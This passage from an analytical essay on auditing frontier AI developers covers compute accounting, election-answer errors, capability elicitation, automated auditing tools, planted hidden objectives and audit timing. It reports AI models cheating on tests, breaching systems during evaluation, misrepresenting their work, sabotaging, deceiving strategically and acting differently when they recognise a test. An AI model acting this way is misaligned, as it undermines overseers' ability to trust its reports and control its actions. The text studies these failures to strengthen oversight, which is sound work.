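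The exclusion makes the audit workable, since the auditor of one developer cannot tell how much of a nationwide loss of skills that developer caused. But it also means a developer could do well in all four categories while adding to harms that affect far more people than any logged incident. Brundage and colleagues do not oppose auditing for such harms, and they suggest that requiring companies to disclose more might help. For example, if every developer published figures on how people use its models at school and at work, researchers could combine them, which an auditor of a single company could not do.

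### Evidence from models, hardware and governance

Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Mökander and colleagues' scheme has no separate category for hardware.

Evidence about models and systems comes mostly from tests. The auditor can test several versions of a model, switch off its filters, or use a version without safeguards to estimate the worst outcome if the safeguards fail. The auditor also examines protections such as user authentication. With deeper access, the auditor can repeat a sample of the company's own tests to check whether the company carried them out as described. The auditor can also use statistical signatures to check that the model being audited is the one customers receive.

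An auditor can use hardware records to find activity that a company hasn't disclosed, a method Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting. The auditor asks how many chips the company has, who has access to them and what they are being used for. Suppose the declared training runs, experiments and customer services account for 80% of the available chip hours. The other 20% could be idle time, poor bookkeeping or the training of an undisclosed model, and the auditor can ask the company to explain it. Compute accounting is technically difficult, and in less intensive audits the auditor will probably have to take the company's figures on trust.

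Governance evidence includes decision records, release checklists, incident reports and interviews with staff. It can show the auditor who approved a release and whether the company followed its own rules. Interviews may also reveal undocumented habits, such as a team regularly cutting corners. Governance also affects how far the auditor should trust other evidence, because a reassuring safety document deserves more scrutiny if its writer was under pressure to meet a launch date.

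A hypothetical case shows why the combination matters. According to a release record, the safety team tested the final version of a model on 1 March. The auditor repeats the tests and gets the same scores. But the hardware records show that the company trained the model for another week after that date. The auditor compares the version on sale with the one the team tested and finds that they differ. An auditor with only the release record and the scores would have no reason to object.

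Outside assessors seldom examine a company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that assessors concentrated on technical systems, often only on models. Few examined a company's safety culture or the controls that apply across its products.

### Seven chatbots and the rules for voting

Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) summarises tests of seven chatbots on questions that voters ask, conducted before the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit commissioned the research from the firm Dewey Digital. The researchers took popular questions from Google's search suggestions and put them, word for word, to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search.

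In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance by causing them to miss a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers on voting had such errors, as did a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. The chatbots also gave no usable answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

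The nonprofit did not specify in its announcement whether the researchers had used the chatbots' websites or their APIs. That choice could have affected the results, because some election safeguards belong to the product and not to the model. In an update on its election work, Anthropic describes a banner that directs Claude's users to TurboVote, a nonpartisan resource for voters, and web search, which Claude needs for events that its training data do not cover. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced in an update of 20 October that ChatGPT now had a comparable feature, which provides official voting information from the organisation Democracy Works. The October sample may therefore mix answers from before and after that feature arrived.

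Even if the researchers used the APIs, missing safeguards might not explain most of Claude's errors. A banner can point users to a better source, but it doesn't correct a wrong deadline in the answer. The average gap Wang and colleagues measured is far smaller than the difference between Claude's and ChatGPT's error rates. But they turned off web search for both products, so their figure excludes the effect of what may be the most important safeguard for questions about voting. A tester could measure the effect of the safeguards by sending every question to the API and the web version at the same time, with each product's usual features on, and publishing separate error rates.

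Anthropic had run its own test of whether Claude would search the web, using more than 600 variations of questions about the midterms. This shows whether the safeguard starts, but Claude can search and still give a wrong answer. States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI also gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions, even though their accuracy was improving.

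An auditor of the whole company could examine both the API and the website. Anthropic offers both, and another business could use the API to build a service for voters. The auditor could ask which safeguards operate in each, who decided that they should differ, and whether Anthropic tells API customers which safeguards are missing. The auditor could also ask whether anyone at the company had measured the error rate before October. The testers had only the answers, so they could establish that there were errors but not why they occurred.

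### Objections to a company-wide scope

Cost is the simplest objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit of one system would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An audit over several months that also covers the company's wider practices might cost $1 million or more, and continuous access could cost several million dollars a year. The largest developers can afford this, but smaller companies might find it hard to justify. If audits are voluntary, careful developers will also bear a cost that their competitors avoid. A shortage of qualified auditors may be a bigger constraint than money, since few experts understand frontier models and many of them hold shares in the companies that need auditing.

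Covering more systems can mean examining each one less thoroughly. An auditor with ten weeks and ten systems has a week for each, which may not be enough to find a dangerous ability that appears only after skilled prompting. The auditor will usually examine a sample and assume that it represents the rest. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even their second assurance level, the near-term goal they set for the most advanced developers, would miss problems in systems outside the sample. An audit meant to prevent portfolio blindness can therefore still suffer from it. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor coordinate specialists who each examine one area in depth. This should help, but it adds to the cost. With a limited budget, it seems better to list all the company's systems first and then test the riskiest ones thoroughly than to test everything lightly.

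A harder objection to answer is that a judgement on a whole company is too vague. An auditor can count a model's wrong answers about voting, but has no agreed unit for measuring safety culture and no agreed way to weigh a good release procedure against a weak password policy. Brundage and colleagues concede that detailed enough criteria do not yet exist and call for research into how to combine the evidence. They also describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, where the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors promise much less. A favourable verdict on an entire AI company could easily create the same misunderstanding.

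Financial auditors manage to review a company's internal controls as well as its figures, and an audit with a wide scope need not give a single grade. One of Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions is that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". The company, a regulator or a second auditor could check that statement against the records and disprove it if it were false. It would be much harder to disprove a statement that the company is safe.

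## What to test in the model itself

An auditor who examines a whole company still needs direct evidence about its models. In 2023, Mökander and colleagues suggested testing a model's performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness. Developers now publish results on different subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a technical report on two of the company's models, covers dangerous abilities in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, as well as safeguards against misuse and deceptive behaviour. An auditor with enough access can also examine the training data.

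| Subject | What goes in | What the auditor measures | What a result can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Hard tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network | Share of tasks completed | The model can do at least this much |
| Behavioural tendencies | Situations in which the model could deceive someone or overstep its instructions | How often it does so | A rate for those situations, not for all use |
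| Safeguards | Attacks on the model and its filters, plus legitimate requests | Share of attacks that succeed and of legitimate requests blocked | A weakness exists, or these attacks did not find one |
| Training data | Samples of the data and records of its sources | Amount of private, hazardous or test-related material | A possible cause of a fault or an inflated score |

### Dangerous capabilities

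A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it succeed. OpenAI describes a test of hacking ability that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) began in July 2026. The institute placed models in controlled imitations of real networks and instructed them to act as cybersecurity experts. Models went beyond the scope of the test in 19 events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. A test of ability can also produce evidence about behaviour if the auditor records everything the model did.

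A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, but a model that fails may still have the ability if the tester gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. The score is therefore only a lower bound on what the model can do. How close that bound is to the model's real ability depends on elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out that ability.

The effect can be large. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of how well AI agents learn, the model scored 13.3% with the official harness. It scored 38.3% after OpenAI turned on two settings from its own products, which retain the model's earlier reasoning and compact long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a similar jump for a later model, Astra, from 62.7% in the standard harness to 99.9% in OpenAI's. The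 better result also cost less. An auditor who tested for hacking skills in a poor harness could underestimate a model just as badly, although these tests did not measure dangerous abilities.

For an August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI tested capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to obtain what it called an upper bound. It ran safety tests at the lowest settings available to users, because most use happens at those settings. Using different settings for the two purposes makes sense, but "upper bound" is too strong because scores also depend on the harness. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum reasoning. For the original GPT-5.6, OpenAI published curves of performance at different levels of effort instead of single scores. If such a curve is still rising at the highest effort tested, an auditor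 should expect more effort to raise the score further.

A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model did not cheat. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a human needs for software tasks that the model completes about half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. According to eWeek (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The higher figure was beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. An auditor who published either figure without explaining how cheating was scored would mislead readers.

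### Why auditors ask for versions without safeguards

Refusals also hide abilities. If a model declines to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the auditor does not learn whether it could have done so correctly. This matters because someone may find a way around the refusal, or steal the weights and retrain the model to answer.

OpenAI gave METR access to both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version with the safeguards removed. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering. An auditor needs the unrestricted version to estimate the worst case and the released version to judge the safeguards. The auditor also has to check that removing the safeguards did not damage the model's other abilities, since that would make the worst-case estimate too low.

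### Behaviour, safeguards and training data

A model that can deceive people may rarely do so, which is why auditors test its tendencies separately from its capabilities. UK AISI built RealityTest to find out whether models disclose that they are AI. The institute put questions written by people to 17 text models and 6 speech models in realistic scenarios, and classified each response as a disclosure, an evasion or a claim to be human. When asked directly, the text models disclosed that they were AI in 8% to 92% of cases, depending on the model.

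The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variance in responses, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. An auditor who asks every model a question in only one form could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

An auditor tests safeguards by attacking them. The tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) include jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's refusals) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads). A successful attack may not show that a safeguard has failed in its purpose. For instance, OpenAI's safeguards against hacking with GPT-5.6 are meant to make malicious use at scale harder while letting security staff do their daily work. To judge them, an auditor would have to measure how much effort an attack takes, whether it works repeatedly, and how often the safeguards block legitimate work.

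Developers publish much less about training data. OpenAI's reports describe GPT-5.6's data in general terms, such as publicly available information from the internet and information obtained through partners. Auditors can check very little against such a description. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to training processes and the model's internal workings.

Auditors can use this access to check whether a model has already seen the answers to a test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) explains that answers to BrowseComp, which tests whether models can find obscure information online, have leaked onto the web through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of software. A model can come across them while searching during the test, and a model trained on those pages may be able to answer without searching. Auditors can look for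 exact copies in the training data, but paraphrases are harder to find.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tested in each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models so that those safeguards would not interrupt the tests. The companies agreed only partly on what to examine.

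OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed the system prompt when a user contradicted it, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, or schemed (used deception to pursue a hidden aim). Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* lists sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation and support for human misuse among the subjects Anthropic tested. Anthropic also examined abilities that a model could use to undermine safety tests and oversight. OpenAI noted that some of Anthropic's tests covered less conventional subjects, such as spirituality and bizarre behaviour.

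Both companies therefore looked at misuse and at threats to human control. OpenAI focused more on whether a model follows instructions and gets its facts right, while Anthropic focused more on how it treats users and what it does on its own initiative. These choices affected what readers could learn. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in its tests for made-up facts, whereas its own o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more facts. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it tested except o3, and it was concerned about misuse of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A customer worried about sycophancy would have learned little from OpenAI's tests on its four subjects.

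The scores do not support an exact ranking of the companies. To test conflicts between system prompts and users, OpenAI's testers found conversations that caused trouble for particular models and replayed them to the others. The Claude models did better than o3, but the testers had not designed the conversations to target Claude. In one jailbreak test, the apparent difference between Claude and o3 came from errors by the automatic grader.

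OpenAI also published an example in which Opus 4 identified an attempt to extract a password, reasoned that it should not reveal the password, and then revealed it. An auditor who graded only the reasoning would have missed this failure.

### Automated auditing with Petri

Anthropic used automated auditing agents in its half of the exercise, and in October 2025 it released Petri, an open-source tool of this kind. Anthropic automated these audits because models can behave in far more ways than researchers can test by hand.

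Petri starts from a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to explore, such as the tested model discovering evidence of fraud at work. One language model, the auditor, then simulates the rest of the scenario, including the user and any tools, over many turns. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript for traits such as deception or cooperation with misuse. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

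For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran 181 seeds on every model under test, and three judges scored each of the 362 transcripts per model. Grok 4 deceived users more than the other models. It often took an action nobody had asked for and then misrepresented it when questioned. Anthropic warns that such scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The absolute values depend on how many of the seeds could plausibly bring out the behaviour, so a deception score of 5% does not mean that a model deceives 5% of its users.

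In the third version, users can change the auditor and the connection to the tested model separately. Anthropic also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool for studying one chosen behaviour in depth, and handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. This makes Petri more independent of Anthropic, whose models it tests, but its judgements still come from language models, which can make mistakes.

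### Checking auditors against a known answer

Normally, nobody can check an auditor's finding that a model has no hidden aim. Some researchers have therefore planted an aim in a model and asked auditors to investigate the model without telling them about the aim.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment of this kind, in which Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden objective of reward hacking and trained it to conceal this. Reward hacking means obtaining high scores in training without doing the task as intended. Three of four human teams found the objective. In one technique from the experiment, auditors have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal information it withholds as an assistant. Auditors did worse in a 2025 experiment by Taylor and colleagues, where black-box access was not enough to identify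 models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic tested a lighter version of its own audit on three models trained to sabotage work at the company and two harmless models for comparison. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to judge all five models. The auditor judged all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the harmless models.

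On its own, Petri identified only one of the saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always mentioned the sabotage, but the sabotage was not apparent from the overall report or the average scores. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs' averages stand out less. The human auditor found the saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

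This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from an easy case. Five correct judgements are a small sample, since someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. Treutlein and colleagues also did not train the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result supports only the conclusion that this kind of audit can catch a model that sabotages openly.

AuditBench tests auditing tools on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, in copies of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

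The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with each model and use one extra tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | Another model writes many text openings, which the tested model continues | 58.0% |
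| User messages with a helper | The tested model writes what users might say | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The tested model continues answers that the helper has begun | 51.6% |
| Petri | The agent reads summaries and transcripts of Petri's tests | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters the model's internal values to encourage honest answers | 22.3% |

Text completion, user messages and prefilling worked better than ordinary chat only with the helper model. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Petri lowered the overall success rate, but with it the agent identified some behaviours more often, including excessive agreement with users (41 of 64 runs, up from 17). Petri's standard seeds focus on sabotage and similar dangers, so the agent tested for those when it could have explored more freely.

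White-box tools, which read or alter the model's internal activations, had mixed results. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. In one case, a tool that breaks activations into interpretable features helped the agent detect a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, but text completion with a helper detected it in 15.

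These results do not refute the argument by Casper and colleagues that auditors need white-box access. The agent often failed to turn useful evidence into the right guess, and a more capable auditor might do better. The tools also gave the agent no access to the training data. In half of the models, the hidden behaviour came from training on 40,000 documents that described it, and an auditor who could search those documents might have found it quickly.

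The hardest models to audit were those that had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. Their audits succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of these groups a future model with a hidden aim would resemble, so an auditor cannot convert a failed search into a probability that the model is safe.

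### Models that recognise a test

A behavioural test is informative only if the model would act similarly outside the test. In an early study of 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research found that leading models were surprisingly good at telling tests from real conversations (The Decoder, *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*). During a clumsy test of political sycophancy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the testers that it would prefer them to be honest about what was happening (Fortune, 2025). In some BrowseComp runs, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted the answers.

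Anthropic looks for signs that a model recognizes a test, both in its internal activations and in what it writes. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the company's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, internal evidence linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Without that information, the 43% figure is a good reason to trust the audit less, but auditors can't use it to correct the result.

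*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that all six models it examined behaved worse in tests than in real use. Many researchers worry about the opposite. The study compared agents' decisions in long test tasks, where they came across warnings, restrictions or obstacles, with similar decisions in real use. The gap was largest for models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

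Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was being tested had no significant effect. Stating the objective had a substantial effect, and the correct objective moved scores in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a consultant's article, reports a swing of 74 points, apparently for GPT-6.1 Sol. This figure is secondhand, so the evidence that the effect exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

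A small experiment with an Anthropic model fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that offered an obvious opportunity to cheat and added a sentence saying that it belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed. Because the sentence also said what the benchmark measured, the drop does not contradict OpenAI's finding that merely mentioning a test has little effect. The author calls the work very tentative, and this comparison used only one task.

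One way to make models less likely to recognize a test is to make it more realistic. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that sends implausible messages back to the auditor model for rewriting. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of the test by a median of 47.3%. Petri 3.0 has an add-on, Dish, that can run tests with the system prompt and surrounding software a model has in real use.

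More realistic tests can be harder to interpret, though. Some models overlooked the better-hidden opportunities for misbehaviour in Petri 2.0, so a lower rate of unrequested actions did not necessarily mean better conduct. Anthropic also developed the changes using cases in which models said outright that they were being tested, and it had no concrete evidence of how much the changes reduced cases in which models recognised a test without saying so.

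A fall in how often a model says it is being tested can therefore be ambiguous. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or mentioned recognising them less often. METR makes a similar point about bad behaviour in general. It could become more worried if future models display much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

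### Models that recognise the tester

The user's identity can also affect the result. In a study that the nonprofit laboratory Transluce published in August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities. These came in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude saw each user's name, email address and occupation through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

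In the four tasks, Claude had to predict its own actions in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade an answer, and respond to possibly harmful requests. None of the tasks was directly related to the user's identity.

The average effects were small but statistically significant. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problems. Its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. With the invented employees of the same organisations, its answers shifted less but in the same direction, so the employer's name alone had some influence.

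Individual names could matter much more. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5 points less confident in its predicted actions, reasoned before answering in 25 points more of the trials, and was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. It was 14 points more likely to treat such requests as suspicious when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model will treat every expert the same way.

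Zhong and colleagues repeated part of the study on 24 models from six families, comparing Askell with ordinary users. Her name lowered the confidence of 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Older models often showed in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. This happened in 64% of reasoning traces from GLM-4.6 and 30% from Claude Opus 4.5. The rate was below 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models, although their answers still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%.

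This doesn't prove that the newer models are concealing anything, and the study found no obviously harmful behaviour. But Claude's lower confidence persisted in broadly the same form when the researchers turned its reasoning off, so the effect may not require explicit reasoning. An auditor who looks for signs of recognition only in the reasoning will miss it. Auditors should also repeat some of their tests under ordinary identities, because a model may be more cautious with a well-known safety researcher than with the public.

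### The dispute over sampling real use

Another possible remedy is to examine what models do in ordinary use. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that test environments are not enough and that auditors must sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and took part in the study of user identities, objects in the same article that sampling "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

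Transluce itself used this method in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), which examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% of sessions contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. In one session, an agent deleted a software test it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the set. Because the sessions were real, the study didn't need invented scenarios, and its rates describe actual work, at least for the kinds of users in the sample.

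Steinhardt's objection still holds for harms that are rare or have not happened yet. If a model would help design a pathogen but no user in the sample has asked it to, the auditor will find no sign of this in the sample. Deliberate testing is the only way to get evidence of such abilities before someone causes harm. For everyday behaviour, an auditor can use samples to check the tests, as Hsu and Arnesen did when they compared test results with similar decisions in real use. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two, and an auditor with the same access could put less weight on tests where the gap is large.

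## At which stages of development audits take place

A developer can compare tests with real use only after people have started using the model, and by then the developer has made most of the decisions that a test could have influenced. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) addresses this problem by placing internal audits inside product development. A company's own auditors review a product in steps while their colleagues are still building it, and the documents from each step together form the audit report.

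Mökander and colleagues placed the model audit between a language model's initial training and its release. In an open letter they cite, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called it important that efforts like OpenAI's "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems". But a company makes several decisions before release, and some of the early ones are hard to reverse.

| Stage | Evidence available | Decisions still open | Still unknown |
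|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Plans, security measures, forecasts, results from earlier models | Whether to train, at what scale, on which data, behind what security | Which abilities and tendencies the model will have |
| During training | Checkpoints, training records, monitoring alerts | Pausing, changing the data or rewards, adding safeguards | How much later training will change the model |
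| Before internal deployment | Tests of a working model in isolation | Which staff may use it, with which tools and permissions | How it behaves on long, real tasks |
| Before release | Tests of a nearly final model, records of internal use | Release, delay, restriction or cancellation | What the public will do with it |
| After release | Usage logs, incidents, outside research | Repair, restriction or withdrawal | Rare harms, and harms the developer cannot observe |

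### Before and during training

Before training there is no model to test, so the auditor examines the company's plans and procedures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies. Their shared elements include the model abilities that would call for new protections, measures against theft of the weights, and conditions for halting deployment. At this stage, an auditor can check whether those conditions are specific enough to tell later if they have been met. A company that writes them after seeing the test results can choose conditions that allow it to deploy its model.

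An early audit can inform decisions about security better than other decisions, because the auditor does not need to know exactly what the model will be able to do. Security decisions are also urgent, because once the weights exist, a thief can take them even if the company stops training and never releases the model. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow for more security.

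The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argues in *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* that regulation should begin before development, partly because dangerous capabilities may emerge only after deployment. This is a fair criticism of tests before release, but a capability that testers cannot find in a finished model is even harder to foresee in a plan. Rules that apply before development therefore have to cover what the company does, such as how it protects the weights and when it will stop development, because there are no test results yet.

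Auditors can test checkpoints during training, and the results can oblige a developer to add safeguards long before release. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model.

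In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for urgency: the company's models had breached Hugging Face the month before, and preliminary evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not wait for a conclusive test, as waiting would have meant continuing to train a model that might already need stronger safeguards.

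Monitoring also provides evidence for audits. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was expanding automated monitoring of its models' reasoning and tool use. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, OpenAI halts the process that caused it. An auditor could sample alerts and check whether staff kept to the limit.

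An audit done before training ends cannot establish how the finished model will behave. Reinforcement learning is one of the main sources of new ability, and Mills notes that more capable models also get better at gaming their rewards, including by bypassing safeguards when doing so raises their score. A checkpoint from before a long run of this training could therefore make the final model look weaker and more honest than it will be.

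### The case against waiting for release

METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that release is too late for the main safety check. Crash-testing cars and checking toys for choking hazards before release works because most of the danger begins when customers get the product. The same timing would work for AI if most of its risk came from malicious customers or mass adoption.

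METR describes three dangers that exist even if no customer has access to a model. Thieves can steal the weights and use the model. Employees can misuse a powerful model that the public does not know exists. And a model that acts on its own could pursue aims nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its weights to computers outside the company's control. METR thinks developers of such models should take precautions early, as laboratories do with dangerous pathogens. At a minimum, it asks companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It still considers tests before public release necessary, because they can prevent harms such as cybercrime by customers.

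Much of this was a prediction in January 2025, but there is now evidence for parts of it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models autonomously breached Hugging Face during safety testing in July 2026. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models accessed real organisations' systems during evaluations. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, concluded that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

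The breach affected an outside organisation even though the models had not been released. It does not prove that the models had aims of their own, since OpenAI was testing their ability to hack. But it complicates METR's remedy, because the test itself created the danger. If auditors test powerful models earlier, someone must first check that the test environment is isolated.

Mills's November 2026 account supports METR's premise more strongly. Her sources describe unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI that are far more powerful than the public ones and difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The sources are anonymous, but there is public evidence of the gap in ability, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Staff at both companies are also debating whether to reserve future frontier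 models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

None of this shows how often employees misuse internal models or thieves steal them. But METR's argument doesn't depend on either being common, because it concerns models powerful enough that one failure could do great damage.

Companies differed in 2025 on when outside tests took place. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI developers on safety, asked whether these tests had come before or after broad internal deployment. One company said outsiders had finished their tests of situational awareness, scheming and hacking beforehand, but had not finished all their other tests. Another said the outside tests had finished afterward.

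### Unfinished models, false alarms and delay

A model is hard to audit while developers are still changing it, and some of its faults may appear only when people use it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to work autonomously for very long periods. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

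OpenAI takes this as support for gradual deployment, since it does not expect test conditions ever to match actual use perfectly. The case gives good reason not to treat any test before internal use as sufficient, though it does little to justify skipping one, because OpenAI could act on the failures only by having limited and monitored access from the start. The sensible order is to test dangerous capabilities and containment before anyone uses the model, let a small group use it under supervision, and audit the record of that use before giving the whole company access. This order would also satisfy METR, whose minimum concerns *widespread* internal use.

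False alarms are a bigger problem when auditors test many checkpoints. Suppose a company tests 1,000 checkpoints, 50 of which have a dangerous fault. The test detects 90% of the faulty checkpoints and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. This produces 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two thirds of the alarms are false. If the company retests the flagged checkpoints with an equally accurate test that makes unrelated errors, about 40 correct alarms and 10 false ones remain, but the second test misses four or five faulty checkpoints that the first one caught.

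Early checks also take time and computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work, and eWeek expects longer waits for new products. Earlier outside audits would also worsen the shortage of auditors and increase the risk of leaks.

These are good reasons to keep early audits narrow, but weaker reasons to delay auditing until release. A short test for the most dangerous capabilities, repeated when something alarming turns up, takes far fewer resources than a full audit of every checkpoint. Delay is risky because a dangerous ability in an unfinished model can do harm even if the finished model turns out to be safe. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is still hard to securely contain something much smarter than its builders.

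### Which version to test before release

Auditors who test a model before release have the most complete version but usually the least time. Suppose a developer plans to launch on 1 June. If it gives the auditor a checkpoint on 1 April, the auditor has two months for testing, but the developer will continue training the model for seven of those weeks. If it waits until 22 May to provide the final version, the auditor has ten days to test it, write up the results and persuade the company to act on them.

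Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes an audit that took place before training had finished. Apollo Research tested an early version, found high rates of strategic deception, and advised against deploying that version even internally. Anthropic judged that it had largely fixed the problem in later training and released a later version. The test came early enough to help with the fix, but its results did not describe the model that customers received.

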